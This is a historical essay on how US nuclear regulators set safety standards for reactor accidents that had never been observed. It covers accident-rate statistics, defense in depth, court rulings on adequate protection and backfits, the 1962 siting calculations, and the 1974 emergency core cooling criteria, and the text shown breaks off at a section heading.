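# US nuclear safety standards for reactor accidents never yet observed, and their use in AI policy

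## The legal standard and the missing accident record

US reactor safety regulation is the set of laws, agency rules and court decisions that determine how safe a nuclear power plant must be before its owner may run it. Congress opened nuclear power to private companies in 1954 and put the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) in charge of licensing them. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) took over that work in 1975. The accident that worried these agencies most was a melted core at a large commercial plant, which had never happened before 1979, but they still had to account for it when licensing plants. Congress had told them to give the public "adequate protection" but had not defined it, so they had to decide how safe plants must be and what evidence could substitute for an accident record. People who work on AI policy have since taken an interest in how the agencies did this, because they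 also want rules for disasters that have not yet happened.

### How a reactor can hurt people

A power reactor makes heat by splitting uranium atoms. The fragments, called fission products, are intensely radioactive and build up in the fuel as the plant runs. They harm nobody while they stay there, but they keep giving off heat that operators cannot switch off, even after stopping the chain reaction. This decay heat starts at 6 or 7 percent of full power and is still about half a percent a day later. For a plant that makes 1,000 megawatts of electricity, and roughly three times that in heat, this means some 200 megawatts at shutdown and 15 the next day. Pumps have to carry the heat away, and they need water and electricity. If the cooling stops for long enough, the core melts and fission products escape from the fuel. The last barrier between them and the people living nearby is the containment,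 a heavy, nearly airtight steel or concrete structure around the reactor.

Regulators classify possible events at a plant by their severity and expected frequency. The NRC's *Severe Accident Regulatory Decisions* (2025) describes the classes. Hossein Nourbakhsh wrote this history for the office of the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards (ACRS), a panel of independent experts that advises the agency. Small upsets will happen at least once in a plant's life, and the plant should withstand them with its fuel intact. A design-basis accident will probably never happen at a given plant, but the designers must assume that it does and show that any harm beyond the site boundary would stay within stated limits. In a severe accident, multiple failures damage or melt the core, and a great deal of radioactive material may escape. For a long time, regulators wrote very few rules about coping with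 severe accidents. They concentrated on making such accidents unlikely and assumed that accidents so unlikely needed no further preparation.

The AEC was awkwardly placed to make that kind of judgment because it built nuclear weapons, promoted private nuclear power, and was also supposed to protect the public from the industry it promoted. Walker (2000), who was the NRC's own historian, calls these functions "in many respects inseparable and incompatible" in *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation*. In 1955, Commissioner Willard Libby said he worried that unnecessary regulation would end the new industry before it got started. Congress broke up the AEC in 1974, partly to end this conflict, and gave its licensing work, but not its promotional role, to the NRC. The ACRS advised both agencies and reviewed each license application independently.

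### The accidents that had happened

Before March 1979, nobody had seen a core melt at a large light-water reactor, the type US utilities were buying, which is cooled by ordinary water. That month, about half the core melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. Other reactors had already had accidents, so "never observed" needs some qualification. The Canadian research reactor NRX damaged its core in 1952. Operators partly melted the core of EBR-I, a small experimental reactor in Idaho, in 1955. In 1961 SL-1, a small Army reactor also in Idaho, exploded and killed the three men working on it. Some fuel melted in 1966 at Fermi 1, a modest commercial plant near Detroit with an unusual design.

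The small accidents were worth studying, but they were little help in estimating how often a large light-water plant would fail. In the mid-1950s, according to Walker, the AEC did not know how radiation would change reactor materials, how well steel would withstand stress inside a reactor, or how water would react with uranium and several other elements. Experience might have filled these gaps if the industry had built the same plant repeatedly, but it did not. *Unresolved Safety Issues in Nuclear Power Plant Licensing*, a 1980 note in the *Columbia Journal of Environmental Law*, quotes testimony by an NRC official, Minogue, that the rush to larger reactors had produced "a generation of prototypes".

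### How much a clean record can prove

If all the plants were alike, enough years without a severe accident might settle the question, but we would need to work out how many.

The unit is the reactor-year, one reactor operating for one year. If severe accidents strike at random, at a constant rate of λ per reactor-year, then the chance of seeing none in N reactor-years is e^(−λN). To find the highest rate that a clean record still allows at 95 percent confidence, set this chance equal to 5 percent. Then λN is the natural logarithm of 20, which is very nearly 3, and the upper bound on the rate is

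λ ≈ 3/N.

If reactors run for 1,000 reactor-years without an accident, the accident rate could still be as high as 3 in 1,000 reactor-years. Any higher rate would have produced at least one accident in that time with more than 95 percent probability. Showing that the rate is no higher than 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 reactor-years without an accident, which would take a fleet of a hundred reactors three centuries.

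In 1973 the Atomic Energy Commission's staff suggested keeping the rate of serious accidents, defined by the radiation dose to people outside the plant, below one in a million. Nourbakhsh recounts in the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy* (2025) that the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards proposed a goal of 1 in 10,000 for large-scale melting of the fuel in 1980.

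The 1980 law note puts the experience then available at about four hundred reactor-years. Leave Three Mile Island out and treat all of those years as clean:

| True rate per reactor-year | Chance of 400 clean reactor-years | Clean reactor-years needed to show this rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 2% | 300 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 67% | 3,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 96% | 30,000 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 99.96% | 3,000,000 |

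The record made a rate of 1 in 100 look very doubtful, but it provided almost no evidence for distinguishing 1 in 10,000 from 1 in a million. The upper bound, 3/400, is about 1 in 130. At that rate, a fleet of seventy reactors would have a core melt roughly every other year. I doubt anyone in the industry believed the rate was that high, but the operating record alone did not rule it out.

Lowering the required confidence does not help much. Even at 50 percent confidence, it takes about 7,000 reactor-years without an accident to show that the rate is no higher than 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year. A first accident would also leave the rate uncertain. After one accident in 400 reactor-years, the usual 90 percent confidence interval would run from about 1 in 8,000 to about 1 in 80 per reactor-year.

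In 1957, the AEC had already estimated that the worst accident would happen once in 100,000 to 1 billion years of reactor operation. *NRC historian details 'safe enough' reactor debate* (Behr, 2021) reports this from a history by Thomas Wellock, Walker's successor. The ends of that range differ by a factor of 10,000, and the people who made the estimate conceded that nobody knew whether the figures were realistic.

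### Arguing without a record

Since running the plants could not supply the evidence, it had to come from analysis. The AEC explained its approach to Congress in a March 1956 letter, which Nourbakhsh summarizes. Under this approach, engineers should recognize every accident that could release a dangerous amount of radioactive material, design and operate the reactor so that such accidents are acceptably improbable, and then use containment and distance to protect people in case one happens anyway. Recognizing every such accident is a lot to ask, and if engineers miss one, people have only whatever protection the general-purpose barriers happen to provide.

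That is the main argument for defense in depth, the use of several independent layers of prevention and mitigation, so that no single failure harms the public. The builders use conservative designs and check their work. They add backup pumps and power supplies for the malfunctions they can foresee, then put a containment around the reactor in case they were wrong. The 1980 law note describes this as a conservative response to the shortage of operating data, which seems right.

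The AEC relied on deterministic analysis to decide whether the layers were good enough. An analyst assumes that a specified accident occurs, such as a large pipe breaking, makes cautious assumptions about everything uncertain, and checks that the plant can withstand it. The analyst does not consider how likely the accident is, so the method can be used without an accident record. However, it does not show how much risk remains, and it covers only the accidents on the list.

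The alternative is probabilistic risk assessment (PRA), in which the analyst lists the sequences of failures that could lead to an accident and estimates the frequency and consequences of each. The NRC first applied this approach in full to light-water plants in the Reactor Safety Study of 1975. PRA gets around the 3/N problem by breaking a rare event into common ones, so engineers can test a pump a few hundred times instead of waiting 30,000 years for a core melt. If three backup systems each fail once in a hundred tries, independently of one another, all three fail together once in a million tries.

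Multiplying the probabilities works only if the three systems fail independently. If a flood, or a mistake by the same maintenance crew, disables all three once in a thousand tries, the chance that all three fail is close to one in a thousand, and the multiplied figure is worthless. Engineers call this a common-cause failure, and it threatens defense in depth as much as the arithmetic. Behr quotes Wellock quoting an NRC official who called each risk assessment a "statement of optimism" that the engineers understand the plant well enough.

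### What the law asks for

Section 182(a) of the Atomic Energy Act requires the Commission to ensure that the use of nuclear material will "provide adequate protection to the health and safety of the public." In its own rules and decisions, the Commission usually uses the phrase "no undue risk" instead. In *Union of Concerned Scientists v. U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, Judge Abner Mikva of the federal appeals court in Washington concluded that the Commission uses the two phrases interchangeably (Mikva, 1987). Neither phrase means zero risk, as the same court had already held several times.

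"Adequate protection" is how safe a plant must be, and "reasonable assurance" is how sure the regulator must be that the plant is that safe. Before licensing a plant to operate, the Commission must find reasonable assurance that the company can run it without endangering the public. Courts have sometimes treated the two expressions as equivalent, but they set separate requirements. A regulator could insist on a very low risk but accept weak evidence that a plant achieves it, or the reverse.

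The license applicant has the burden of proving reasonable assurance by a preponderance of the evidence, meaning that its case is more likely right than wrong. In practice, it does this by showing that the plant complies with the Commission's regulations, because the agency and the courts presume that a compliant plant is safe enough. This presumption is sensible because the Commission wrote the regulations to secure adequate protection, and arguing them again for every plant would be wasteful.

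*Unresolved Safety Issues in Nuclear Power Plant Licensing* describes how this presumption hinders someone who thinks the regulations are too weak. An opponent must point to something special about the particular plant that casts doubt on the rule. If the problem affects every plant of the type, the staff can call it "generic" and take it up elsewhere while construction continues. Only clear evidence of actual danger shifts the burden to the agency, which need not speculate about problems beyond current data. Nobody has such evidence for an accident that has never happened, so the missing accident record counted mostly against the objectors, although the applicant was just as ignorant. The note concludes that the presumption had become impossible to rebut. That is a little strong, since the staff did have to describe the generic problems and meet the low standard of giving a plausible reason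 for going ahead.

The Supreme Court helped establish this approach in 1961, when it ruled that the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) could let construction of a reactor start on a provisional safety judgment, as long as it made a definitive finding of safety before the plant operated. The case concerned Fermi 1, which a group of utilities led by Detroit Edison applied to build in January 1956, within thirty miles of both Detroit and Toledo. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards told the AEC privately that there was not enough information to give assurance that the reactor could run there without public hazard, but the AEC granted a construction permit anyway. Three labor unions sued, arguing unsuccessfully that the AEC had to find the plant safe before anyone built it.

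The unions also worried that no agency would refuse a license to a finished plant after so much money had been spent on it. The Court answered that the company was building at its own risk, that the AEC had no authority to consider the investment, and that a license might never be granted. The AEC granted the license, and three years later some of the fuel melted after a loose piece of metal blocked the flow of coolant. The accident hurt no one, but it suggests that the ACRS had been right to think there was more to learn.

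### Where cost may count

The courts did not decide until 1987 whether safety regulators may consider cost at all, a broader question than whether the AEC could consider a company's sunk investment. The dispute was over backfits, which are new safety requirements that the Commission imposes on a plant that already has its permit or license.

The AEC's first backfit rule, issued in 1970, let the agency order a change that would give "substantial, additional protection" required for public health and safety. The presidential commission on Three Mile Island complained that the rule had not made the NRC consider systematically whether older plants needed improvement. In 1985, the head of an NRC reform task force said that backfits had cost consumers billions of dollars and in some cases may have made plants less safe. Auditors at GAO, which investigates federal agencies for Congress, thought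 the NRC should impose new requirements only when a designated official had a documented analysis showing a substantial increase in protection.

The 1985 rule still required a substantial increase in safety and added that the benefit had to justify the cost. The staff had to weigh nine factors, including the change in risk to the public, the radiation dose to workers, the cost of installation and downtime, and any new danger from making the plant more complicated. The rule made an exception for backfits needed to prevent undue risk, but the Commission interpreted it oddly. In its brief to the court, the Commission said that cost could not excuse a failure to meet the "no undue risk" standard, but that before making the standard stricter, it would consider whether the extra safety was worth the money.

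The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, sued to stop the Commission from considering cost in any backfit decision. Mikva would not go that far. He read the Act as having two tiers. Under section 182(a), the Commission must ensure adequate protection regardless of cost, both in defining adequate protection and in applying the definition to a particular plant. Under section 161, it may also require more safety than that. Because this second power is optional, the Commission may weigh cost before using it. The Commission read its own rule as allowing it to consider cost when defining adequate protection, so the court threw out the whole rule.

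Mikva argued partly from silence, since Congress had written a cost-benefit test for flood control in 1936 but had not written one here. He also used the Commission's own 1973 decision on the Maine Yankee plant against it. In that decision, the Commission had refused to balance risk against benefit, reasoning that a plant "is no safer because it is needed". That is hard to dispute as physics, but "adequate" may not be a purely physical notion, and the court admitted that the word leaves some discretion. The 1980 law note had assumed that the regulations reflected the agency's view of acceptable cost.

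The NRC issued a new rule in 1988 that still applies the cost test to backfits in general but makes exceptions for three purposes: bringing a plant into compliance with existing requirements, ensuring adequate protection, and defining or redefining adequate protection. The Commission must order any backfit that is necessary for adequate protection. A decade later, NRC staff described the rule as substantially unchanged (NRC 1998). After the 2011 Fukushima accident, the Commission used the adequate-protection exception to order some changes without a cost test.

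The missing accident record also matters for improvements beyond adequate protection. Justifying the cost of a backfit requires an estimate of how much risk it removes, and with no accidents to count, that estimate has to come from a calculation. In the first case, the Union of Concerned Scientists also argued that the rule encouraged undue reliance on PRA and that the analysis left out the money saved when a backfit prevents an accident. The court struck down the rule on other grounds and never ruled on either complaint.

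### Who decides what is adequate

Every affected plant must install a new pump if the Commission classes it as necessary for adequate protection, but the same pump must pass a cost test if the Commission classes it as an extra. The Act does not define adequate protection, and neither do the numerical safety goals that the NRC adopted in 1986.

The Union of Concerned Scientists went back to court and asked for "objective criteria" to separate the two kinds of measure. Without them, it argued, the Commission could quietly consider cost when deciding which kind a measure was. Mikva (1989), in *Union of Concerned Scientists v. U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Com'n*, upheld the new rule but left the group free to contest particular uses of it. The court thought the Commission should be free to make case-by-case judgments from its technical expertise and all the relevant information, without following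 a "mechanical verbal formula".

This had been the regulators' position from the beginning. The chairman of the ACRS told Congress in 1956 that deciding whether a hazard was acceptably low was "a matter of competent judgment". Regulators had little choice then but to rely on judgment, because every proposed reactor was different. That reason was much weaker by 1989, when the country had about a hundred broadly similar plants. A better defense is that a numerical standard would have depended on accident frequencies that no record could confirm, so the number itself might have been a judgment. The objection to an unwritten standard still has force, because a written number at least gives outsiders something to check, and it is very hard to show that an unwritten standard has weakened.

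The Commission refused to put a number on reasonable assurance when asked to do so. The owner of Oyster Creek, a nuclear plant in New Jersey, wanted to run it for another twenty years, but water had corroded part of the steel shell around the reactor. The shell had to average at least 0.736 inch thick in the damaged region, a figure engineers had chosen so that the stresses in a postulated accident would be half of what would make the shell fail. Citizens' groups argued that the owner should have to show with 95 percent confidence that the steel met this minimum. In the NRC's *AmerGen Energy Company, LLC (License Renewal for Oyster Creek Nuclear Generating Station)* (2009), the commissioners replied that reasonable assurance does not correspond to 95 percent "(or any other percent)" confidence. It depends on sound technical judgment about the particular case and on compliance with the regulations,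 which the owner had to show only by a preponderance of the evidence.

The refusal is striking because data were available at Oyster Creek. Unlike a core melt, the thickness of a steel wall can be measured, and inspectors had taken more than a thousand ultrasonic readings to find the thinnest spots. A 95 percent test would have been feasible. The Commission preferred to keep its caution in the engineering requirement, a safety factor of two, and asked only whether the plant probably met it. One of the three judges on the licensing board, Baratta, agreed that the true safety factor was likely above two, but did not think there was enough information to know what it was. The commissioners let the renewal stand and told their staff to review more closely a new structural analysis that the owner had promised to perform.

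## Siting reactors by an assumed core melt, 1957 to 1967

Half a century before the Oyster Creek dispute, the AEC had to decide how far a reactor should be from the nearest town. It had no large accidents to learn from, so it assumed that the core had melted and calculated how much radiation would reach people living nearby.

### The worst case on paper

The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) made its first estimate of the damage from a reactor accident because of an argument about insurance. Private insurers would cover a plant for up to $60 million, and the industry wanted the government to cover more. In July 1956, Senator Clinton Anderson asked the AEC how much harm a runaway reactor could do. By March 1957, Brookhaven National Laboratory had prepared the AEC report *Theoretical Possibilities and Consequences of Major Accidents in Large Nuclear Power Plants*, which soon became known by its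 document number, WASH-740.

The Brookhaven team imagined a reactor producing 500 megawatts of heat, about thirty miles from a major city. It had run for 180 days and built up a nearly full load of fission products. They worked through three accidents in several kinds of weather. Mazuzan, in *Controlling the Atom*, a history he wrote with Walker, gives the results:

| What escapes | Deaths | Injuries |
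|---|---|---|
| All fission products leave the core, but the containment holds | None likely | None likely |
| The noble gases, the iodine and 1% of the strontium reach the open air | 2 to 900 | 10 to 13,000 |
| Half of all fission products reach the open air | 0 to 3,400 | 0 to 43,000 |

Property damage in the worst case ranges from $500,000 to about $7 billion. The core also fails completely in the first case, but the containment holds, so nobody is hurt.

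The team would not vouch for any probability. The AEC's 1957 range for the worst accident, once in 100,000 to 1 billion years of reactor operation, came from experts whom the team had asked to guess. Some experts refused because a number would suggest more knowledge than they had. Those who answered thought fission products were much more likely to escape into the containment than the worst accident was to happen, at between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10,000 per reactor per year. The pessimistic ends of the two ranges imply that the containment would fail in about one in a hundred such escapes, and the optimistic ends imply one in 100,000.

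The team still used the most pessimistic guess for the worst accident in its calculation. It estimated that, with a hundred reactors running, a person's annual chance of dying in a reactor accident would be 1 in 50 million, compared with 1 in 5,000 for a car accident.

Congress passed the insurance law that year, but the estimated deaths were easier to remember than the odds. Nearly two decades later, Time magazine wrote that this example had probably turned more people against nuclear power than any other argument from its critics.

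### Distance or containment

The earliest government reactors had no containment, so the AEC relied mainly on distance to protect the public. By 1948 its first safety committee, the forerunner of the ACRS, had a rule of thumb for that distance in miles: 0.01 times the square root of the reactor's power in kilowatts of heat. This gives one mile for a 10-megawatt reactor and seventeen for a plant that makes 1,000 megawatts of electricity.

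Utilities wanted to build reactors close to their customers because transmission lines are expensive, and containment offered a way to do that. In the early 1950s, General Electric enclosed a submarine reactor at West Milton, New York, in a large steel shell, and nearly all later US power reactors had a containment as well. Because of this, the AEC let them be built closer to towns, but it had no written standard for how much closer.

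This became awkward in 1958, when a rural cooperative wanted to build a small reactor at Elk River, Minnesota. The applicant estimated that a core melt could give someone at the site boundary a thyroid dose of 4,800 rem in eight hours. (The rem is a unit of radiation dose. A few years later, the AEC limited radiation workers to an average of 5 rem a year to the whole body.) The ACRS worried that approving the site would imply approving that figure as a standard. It approved the site anyway, on condition that the containment met its specified leak rate and that the reactor had more land around it.

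The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) proposed general siting criteria in 1959 and withdrew them after the industry objected. Its later draft notice, *Reactor Site Criteria*, records the complaint that experimental data were too limited to support specific criteria. The AEC then turned down a site in Jamestown, New York, and city officials protested that it was applying requirements that had not existed when they first discussed the project. Congress pressed the agency to write its criteria down.

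### Which accidents count as credible

Clifford Beck, who led the work for the AEC's staff, first had to choose which accident to plan for. The staff settled on the "maximum credible accident", a compromise between planning for the worst conceivable accident, which would have put reactors hundreds of miles from any populated area, and assuming that every safety device would work, which would have allowed them anywhere. *Calculation of Distance Factors for Power and Test Reactor Sites* (DiNunno, Anderson and colleagues, 1962) defines it as an accident at least as hazardous as any other that analysts consider credible during the plant's lifetime. For a water-cooled reactor, this usually meant that a major pipe breaks completely, the cooling water flashes to steam and escapes, and the fuel melts.

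The definition depends heavily on the word "credible". The NRC's *No Undue Risk* describes accidents beyond the design basis as possible but, in the regulators' judgment, too unlikely for designers to consider fully. The AEC made this judgment about probability without a number. The method was meant to spare regulators from estimating how likely an accident was, but they still had to do so roughly when deciding which accidents to leave out. In 1958, one ACRS member pointed out that the committee always assumed a maximum credible accident and had never analyzed its probability.

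The AEC's choice of which failures to assume was also odd. DiNunno and colleagues thought a complete pipe break was extremely unlikely, and the fuel would melt afterward only if the emergency water supply failed or was inadequate. The AEC was willing to assume both failures, yet it treated an additional containment failure as conceivable but not credible.

### The calculation

In 1962 the AEC issued its siting rule, Part 100 of Title 10 of the Code of Federal Regulations. The paper by DiNunno and colleagues, usually called TID-14844 after its document number, supplied a worked method. Here it is for a reactor producing 1,500 megawatts of heat, or about 500 of electricity:

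1. The core melts. It holds about 25,000 curies of iodine-131 per megawatt, or 38 million in all. (A curie is 37 billion radioactive decays per second.)
2. All the noble gases, half the iodine and 1 percent of the solids escape into the containment. This is about 15 percent of the core's total radioactivity.
3. Half of the escaped iodine sticks to walls and equipment. The rest, including about 9 million curies of iodine-131, stays in the air.
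4. The containment holds and leaks 0.1 percent of its contents per day. In the first two hours, about one part in 12,000 gets out, which comes to some 780 curies of iodine-131.
5. A wind of one meter per second carries the leak straight toward one person, in stable weather that disperses it slowly.
6. That person breathes in the iodine, which collects in the thyroid.

Adding up all the iodine isotopes, the thyroid dose from the first two hours is approximately

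D ≈ 0.355 × P / d^1.5 rem,

where P is the reactor's power in megawatts of heat and d is the distance in kilometers. For this reactor, the dose is about 530 rem at one kilometer and falls to 300 rem at about one and a half. DiNunno and colleagues list the distance as 0.88 mile.

The applicant had to control all the land within that distance, the exclusion area. Someone standing at its edge for two hours could receive no more than 300 rem to the thyroid and 25 rem to the whole body. The whole-body dose came mostly from gamma rays shining out of the containment, but for a reactor of this size the thyroid dose from iodine determined the distance. A low population zone surrounded the exclusion area. The same limits applied to someone who stayed at the zone's outer edge while the entire radioactive cloud passed, which put that edge 13.3 miles from the reactor. The nearest population center had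 to be at least a third farther from the reactor than that edge, or 17.7 miles away.

### Where the numbers came from

The 25 rem figure was the once-in-a-lifetime emergency dose that the National Committee on Radiation Protection recommended for radiation workers. The 300 rem figure had less support. The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) director of biology and medicine told the ACRS that no emergency dose for iodine in the thyroid was generally accepted, and Mazuzan calls the number completely arbitrary. An AEC draft nevertheless described both values as conservative. J. A. Swartout of Oak Ridge National Laboratory argued that only 150 rem to the thyroid was justified. By the formula above, his limit would have moved the edge of the low population zone from 13 miles to 21.

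DiNunno and colleagues stated that neither figure was an acceptable dose for the public. Both were reference values for comparing sites, and an arbitrary number is reasonable for that purpose if its users remember that it is arbitrary.

The ACRS told the commissioners in 1960 that experiments could not confirm the proposed numbers and that publishing them might give the public an unwarranted impression of certainty. Beck replied that arbitrary figures were better than the unwritten procedures the staff was using, and that applicants would do more research to "beat the system" by showing that their own reactors were safer. The two sides compromised by calling the criteria a guide. The industry later persuaded the AEC to move the sample calculation out of the rule and into a separate paper, where it would look less binding. In a 1962 press release, *AEC Approves Reactor Site Criteria Guides*,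 the AEC offered an objective basis for siting only as far as current technology allowed.

The calculated distances were also close to what the AEC was already accepting. For the Dresden plant in Illinois, the method gave an exclusion distance of 0.50 mile, the same as the actual distance. For Indian Point, near New York City, it gave 0.48 mile. The actual distance was 0.30 mile, but the AEC thought the plant's double containment made up the difference. DiNunno and colleagues had designed the method to give distances consistent with existing practice, so this agreement is not evidence that the distances were safe. They had turned the AEC's earlier judgments into a procedure that applicants could follow.

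### How much depended on the containment

DiNunno and colleagues acknowledged the uncertainties in their calculation. They estimated that shifts in the wind could reduce the dose by a factor of 2 to 50, and that sprays and filters inside the containment could reduce it by a further factor of 10 to 1,000. In about three-quarters of weather conditions, the leak would disperse 5 to 1,000 times better than they assumed. If the accident happened as described and the containment held, real doses would probably be many times lower than the calculated ones.

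They also listed ways the accident could be worse. The core might release up to six times as much radioactivity into the containment. If the containment failed completely at the start, the consequences would increase by "many orders of magnitude". In step 4 of the calculation, an intact containment holds back all but one part in 12,000 of the airborne iodine during the first two hours. Losing it could therefore multiply the release by up to 12,000, which is more than cautious assumptions about the wind can offset.

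The AEC made some allowance for this through the population center distance, which Beck's staff included partly to prevent lethal doses in a city if the containment failed and released its contents in a single puff. The Atomic Industrial Forum, the industry's association, asked the AEC to delete the requirement because the multiplier of one and a third had no technical basis. The AEC kept it, which seems right, but it gave little protection. By the same formula, the extra distance cuts the dose by about a third, while the puff would raise the thyroid dose more than a hundredfold.

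### Larger plants

For small reactors, it was reasonable to assume that the core would melt and the containment would stay intact. According to Walker, experts were confident that the containment would prevent a massive release even if the core melted through its steel vessel. Elk River produced 58 megawatts of heat at full power, so its decay heat would have been about 4 megawatts at shutdown and 0.3 megawatts a day later. A plant that generates 1,000 megawatts of electricity has about fifty times as much decay heat.

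Utilities moved quickly to plants of that size. One ordered the 515-megawatt Oyster Creek plant in 1963. By the time it started up in 1969, the AEC had issued construction permits for 38 larger plants, 28 of them between 800 and 1,100 megawatts of electricity. Operating experience was still limited to plants of about 200 megawatts or less. The manufacturers did not enlarge the containments in proportion to the reactors. A 1965 update of WASH-740 raised the worst-case death toll from 3,400 to 45,000, according to the Environment and Society Portal's *The Brookhaven Report (WASH-740)*.

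Engineers now saw several ways a melted core could break the containment. The fuel might melt through the concrete floor and continue into the ground, which they called the "China syndrome". It might fall into water and cause a steam explosion, or set off a chemical explosion. The AEC had been treating the fuel and the containment as separate barriers, but in a large plant the same decay heat could destroy both. It no longer made sense to assume a core melt and still use the leak rate of an intact building.

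The siting formula was also a problem for large plants because it called for long distances. TID-14844 lists distances only for reactors producing up to 1,500 megawatts of heat. Extending the formula to 3,000 megawatts, enough heat to generate 1,000 megawatts of electricity, puts the edge of the low population zone at 21 miles and the nearest population center at 28, but utilities were asking to build near suburbs. The AEC could accept a closer site if the plant had good enough safety equipment. Sprays or filters that removed 90% of the airborne iodine would cut the 21 miles to less than 5. As plants got larger and were built closer to cities, their safety depended more on equipment inside a building that the accident might break open.

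In a 1966 report on safety research, the ACRS called for a "vigorous program" to understand how a large core melt would progress. The AEC responded by appointing a task force under William Ergen, a reactor safety expert at Oak Ridge and a former ACRS member.

Ergen's group reported in October 1967 that a core melt was improbable and that the designs for emergency cooling were reliable. It also concluded that if emergency cooling failed after a loss of coolant, the accident could breach the containment. The AEC could therefore no longer count on the containment as an independent last barrier and had to prevent the core from melting. That depended on emergency cooling, and the AEC had very little experimental evidence that emergency cooling worked. The ACRS did not want to rely on prevention alone, and in February 1968 it urged the AEC to study ways of coping with a melted core.

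### Assessing the method

The siting method let the AEC decide on sites before anyone could have collected accident data. Applicants knew what they had to calculate, and outsiders could follow the arithmetic and see which assumptions mattered most. The method also encouraged utilities to build tight containments. If the AEC had let applicants assume that emergency cooling would work, the calculated release of radioactivity into the containment would have been much smaller, and they could have justified a leakier building. Designing for a melted core also gave the public some protection against accidents nobody had thought of.

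A severe assumption at one step of the calculation can hide an untested assumption at the next. Because "assume the core melts" sounds like the worst case, readers can easily believe that the later steps are cautious too. DiNunno and colleagues had described what would happen if the containment failed, but the AEC had classed that failure as not credible, so the calculation did not require applicants to show that the containment would survive the accident.

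The numbers also lasted much longer than a provisional guide should. According to the NRC's history of severe-accident regulation, the release assumptions spread from siting into other requirements, including how well sprays must remove fission products, how much radiation safety equipment must withstand, and whether operators could stay in the control room after an accident. Beck had expected fixed numbers to encourage research that would improve on them, while the ACRS had worried that they would become too rigid. The ACRS was closer to right about the release assumptions, since the NRC did not publish an alternative until February 1995. That alternative used later research on severe accidents to estimate how much radioactive material would escape from the core and when. The NRC withdrew two of the main guides based on the 1962 figures in December 2016.

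## Emergency cooling rules for a pipe break that had never happened

Because a melted core could break the containment, the AEC needed evidence that emergency cooling water would reach a large core in time if the biggest coolant pipe suddenly broke. No commercial plant had ever had such a break. The AEC had sponsored hundreds of small safety experiments since the early 1950s, but Walker writes that they provided little guidance on this accident.

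### What happens when the pipe breaks

A loss-of-coolant accident is a leak that drains the reactor faster than its ordinary water supply can refill it. The regulations cover breaks of every size up to a "double-ended rupture" of the largest pipe, in which the pipe snaps in two and water pours out of both ends. In a pressurized-water reactor, the more common US type, the accident would go roughly like this:

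1. The pressure collapses, and much of the water flashes to steam and rushes out of the break. The chain reaction stops, but the fuel is still hot from normal running and decay heat keeps warming it.
2. Tanks and pumps inject cold water. While steam is still rushing toward the break, it can sweep this water past the core and out of the same hole. Engineers call this bypass.
3. The steam flow weakens, and water collects at the bottom of the reactor vessel.
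4. The water rises through the core and cools the fuel from the bottom up.

The part most at risk is the cladding, the thin zirconium-alloy tubes that hold the uranium pellets. Hot zirconium reacts with steam, producing hydrogen and more heat and leaving the metal brittle. If the emergency cooling water comes too late, the tubes may shatter when it hits them, and the pieces may block the gaps the water must flow through.

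### The Idaho tests

Since the early 1960s, the AEC had been planning to study this accident in the Loss-of-Fluid Test facility (LOFT), a small reactor at its Idaho test station. The project suffered from weak management, a change of design and budget cuts. The AEC also moved money from LOFT and other light-water safety research to the fast breeder, a reactor that makes more fuel than it uses. AEC chairman Glenn Seaborg called the breeder "a priority national goal". The ACRS and the AEC's own regulatory staff complained, with little effect.

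In late 1970 and early 1971, researchers preparing for LOFT ran "semiscale" tests. They heated a simulated core electrically, let the cooling water escape, and then injected emergency coolant. The high steam pressure in the vessel blocked the injected water, and about 90 percent of it flowed out of the break without reaching the core.

The simulated core in these tests was 9 inches long, compared with 144 inches in a power reactor, and the channels that directed the water were quite different. The AEC could reasonably say that the tests did not show that real emergency cooling would fail. But engineers had not predicted the result, which cast doubt on their calculations, and the case for emergency cooling in commercial plants depended on calculations of the same kind.

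### The interim criteria and the hearings

Harold Price, the AEC's director of regulation, gave a task force a month to write a paper on the problem. Meanwhile, the AEC tried to keep the results from the public and even from its overseer in Congress, the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy. Utilities facing power shortages wanted faster licensing, and Seaborg was asking President Nixon to support the breeder reactor. Seaborg also pleaded with the White House budget office for more money for light-water safety research, which he had never done before.

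The commissioners decided to publish "interim acceptance criteria" before the task force had finished. Price announced them in June 1971. In effect, the criteria limited how much heat a reactor could generate, which would force some plants to run at lower power. The Union of Concerned Scientists called the criteria "operationally vague and meaningless". Other critics wanted the AEC to shut down the eleven plants then operating. Scientists at the AEC's own laboratories avoided the critics' alarmist language but shared some of their doubts.

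The AEC then decided to hold one hearing on emergency cooling for all plants, so that it would not have to argue the same questions in every licensing case. The hearing began in early 1972 and took 135 days over a year and a half, producing more than 22,000 pages of transcript. Newspapers reported allegations that the AEC had harassed employees who wanted stricter standards and had stopped research that cast doubt on emergency cooling. The NRC has since left open whether the AEC meddled with the research, but it concedes that safety work competed for money with more popular development programs and that the staff struggled to write well-supported criteria because they lacked important data.

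### Five limits on a calculation

The AEC published its final rule on January 4, 1974. Walker describes the changes from the interim criteria as small but important. The rule is Section 50.46 of Title 10 of the Code of Federal Regulations, and its five criteria still stood in July 2026, in eCFR's *Acceptance criteria for emergency core cooling systems for light-water nuclear power reactors*, the government's online text:

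| Criterion | Limit | What it guards against |
|---|---|---|
| Peak cladding temperature | 2,200°F | Rapid reaction of the cladding with steam, and brittle cladding |
| Cladding oxidation | 17% of the cladding's thickness at any point | Tubes that shatter when the water returns |
| Hydrogen | 1% of what would form if all the cladding around the fuel reacted | A hydrogen fire or explosion |
| Coolable geometry | The core keeps a shape that water can still cool | Swollen or broken tubes that block the flow |
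| Long-term cooling | Low core temperature for as long as decay heat requires | A core that survives the first minutes and melts later |

The main aim was to keep the core in a shape that could still be cooled, known as a coolable geometry. *Review of ECCS Acceptance Criteria and Experimental Basis* (2026) explains that regulators developed the temperature and oxidation limits as surrogates for this aim. The surrogates were practical because an engineer can calculate a temperature much more easily than the shape of a damaged core.

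The word "calculated" appears in all five criteria. A company satisfies them by running a computer model of the accident, because it can't break the main pipe of a working plant as a test. The limits therefore protect the public only as well as the model represents the accident, and the semiscale tests had just given reason to distrust the models.

### Making the calculation pessimistic

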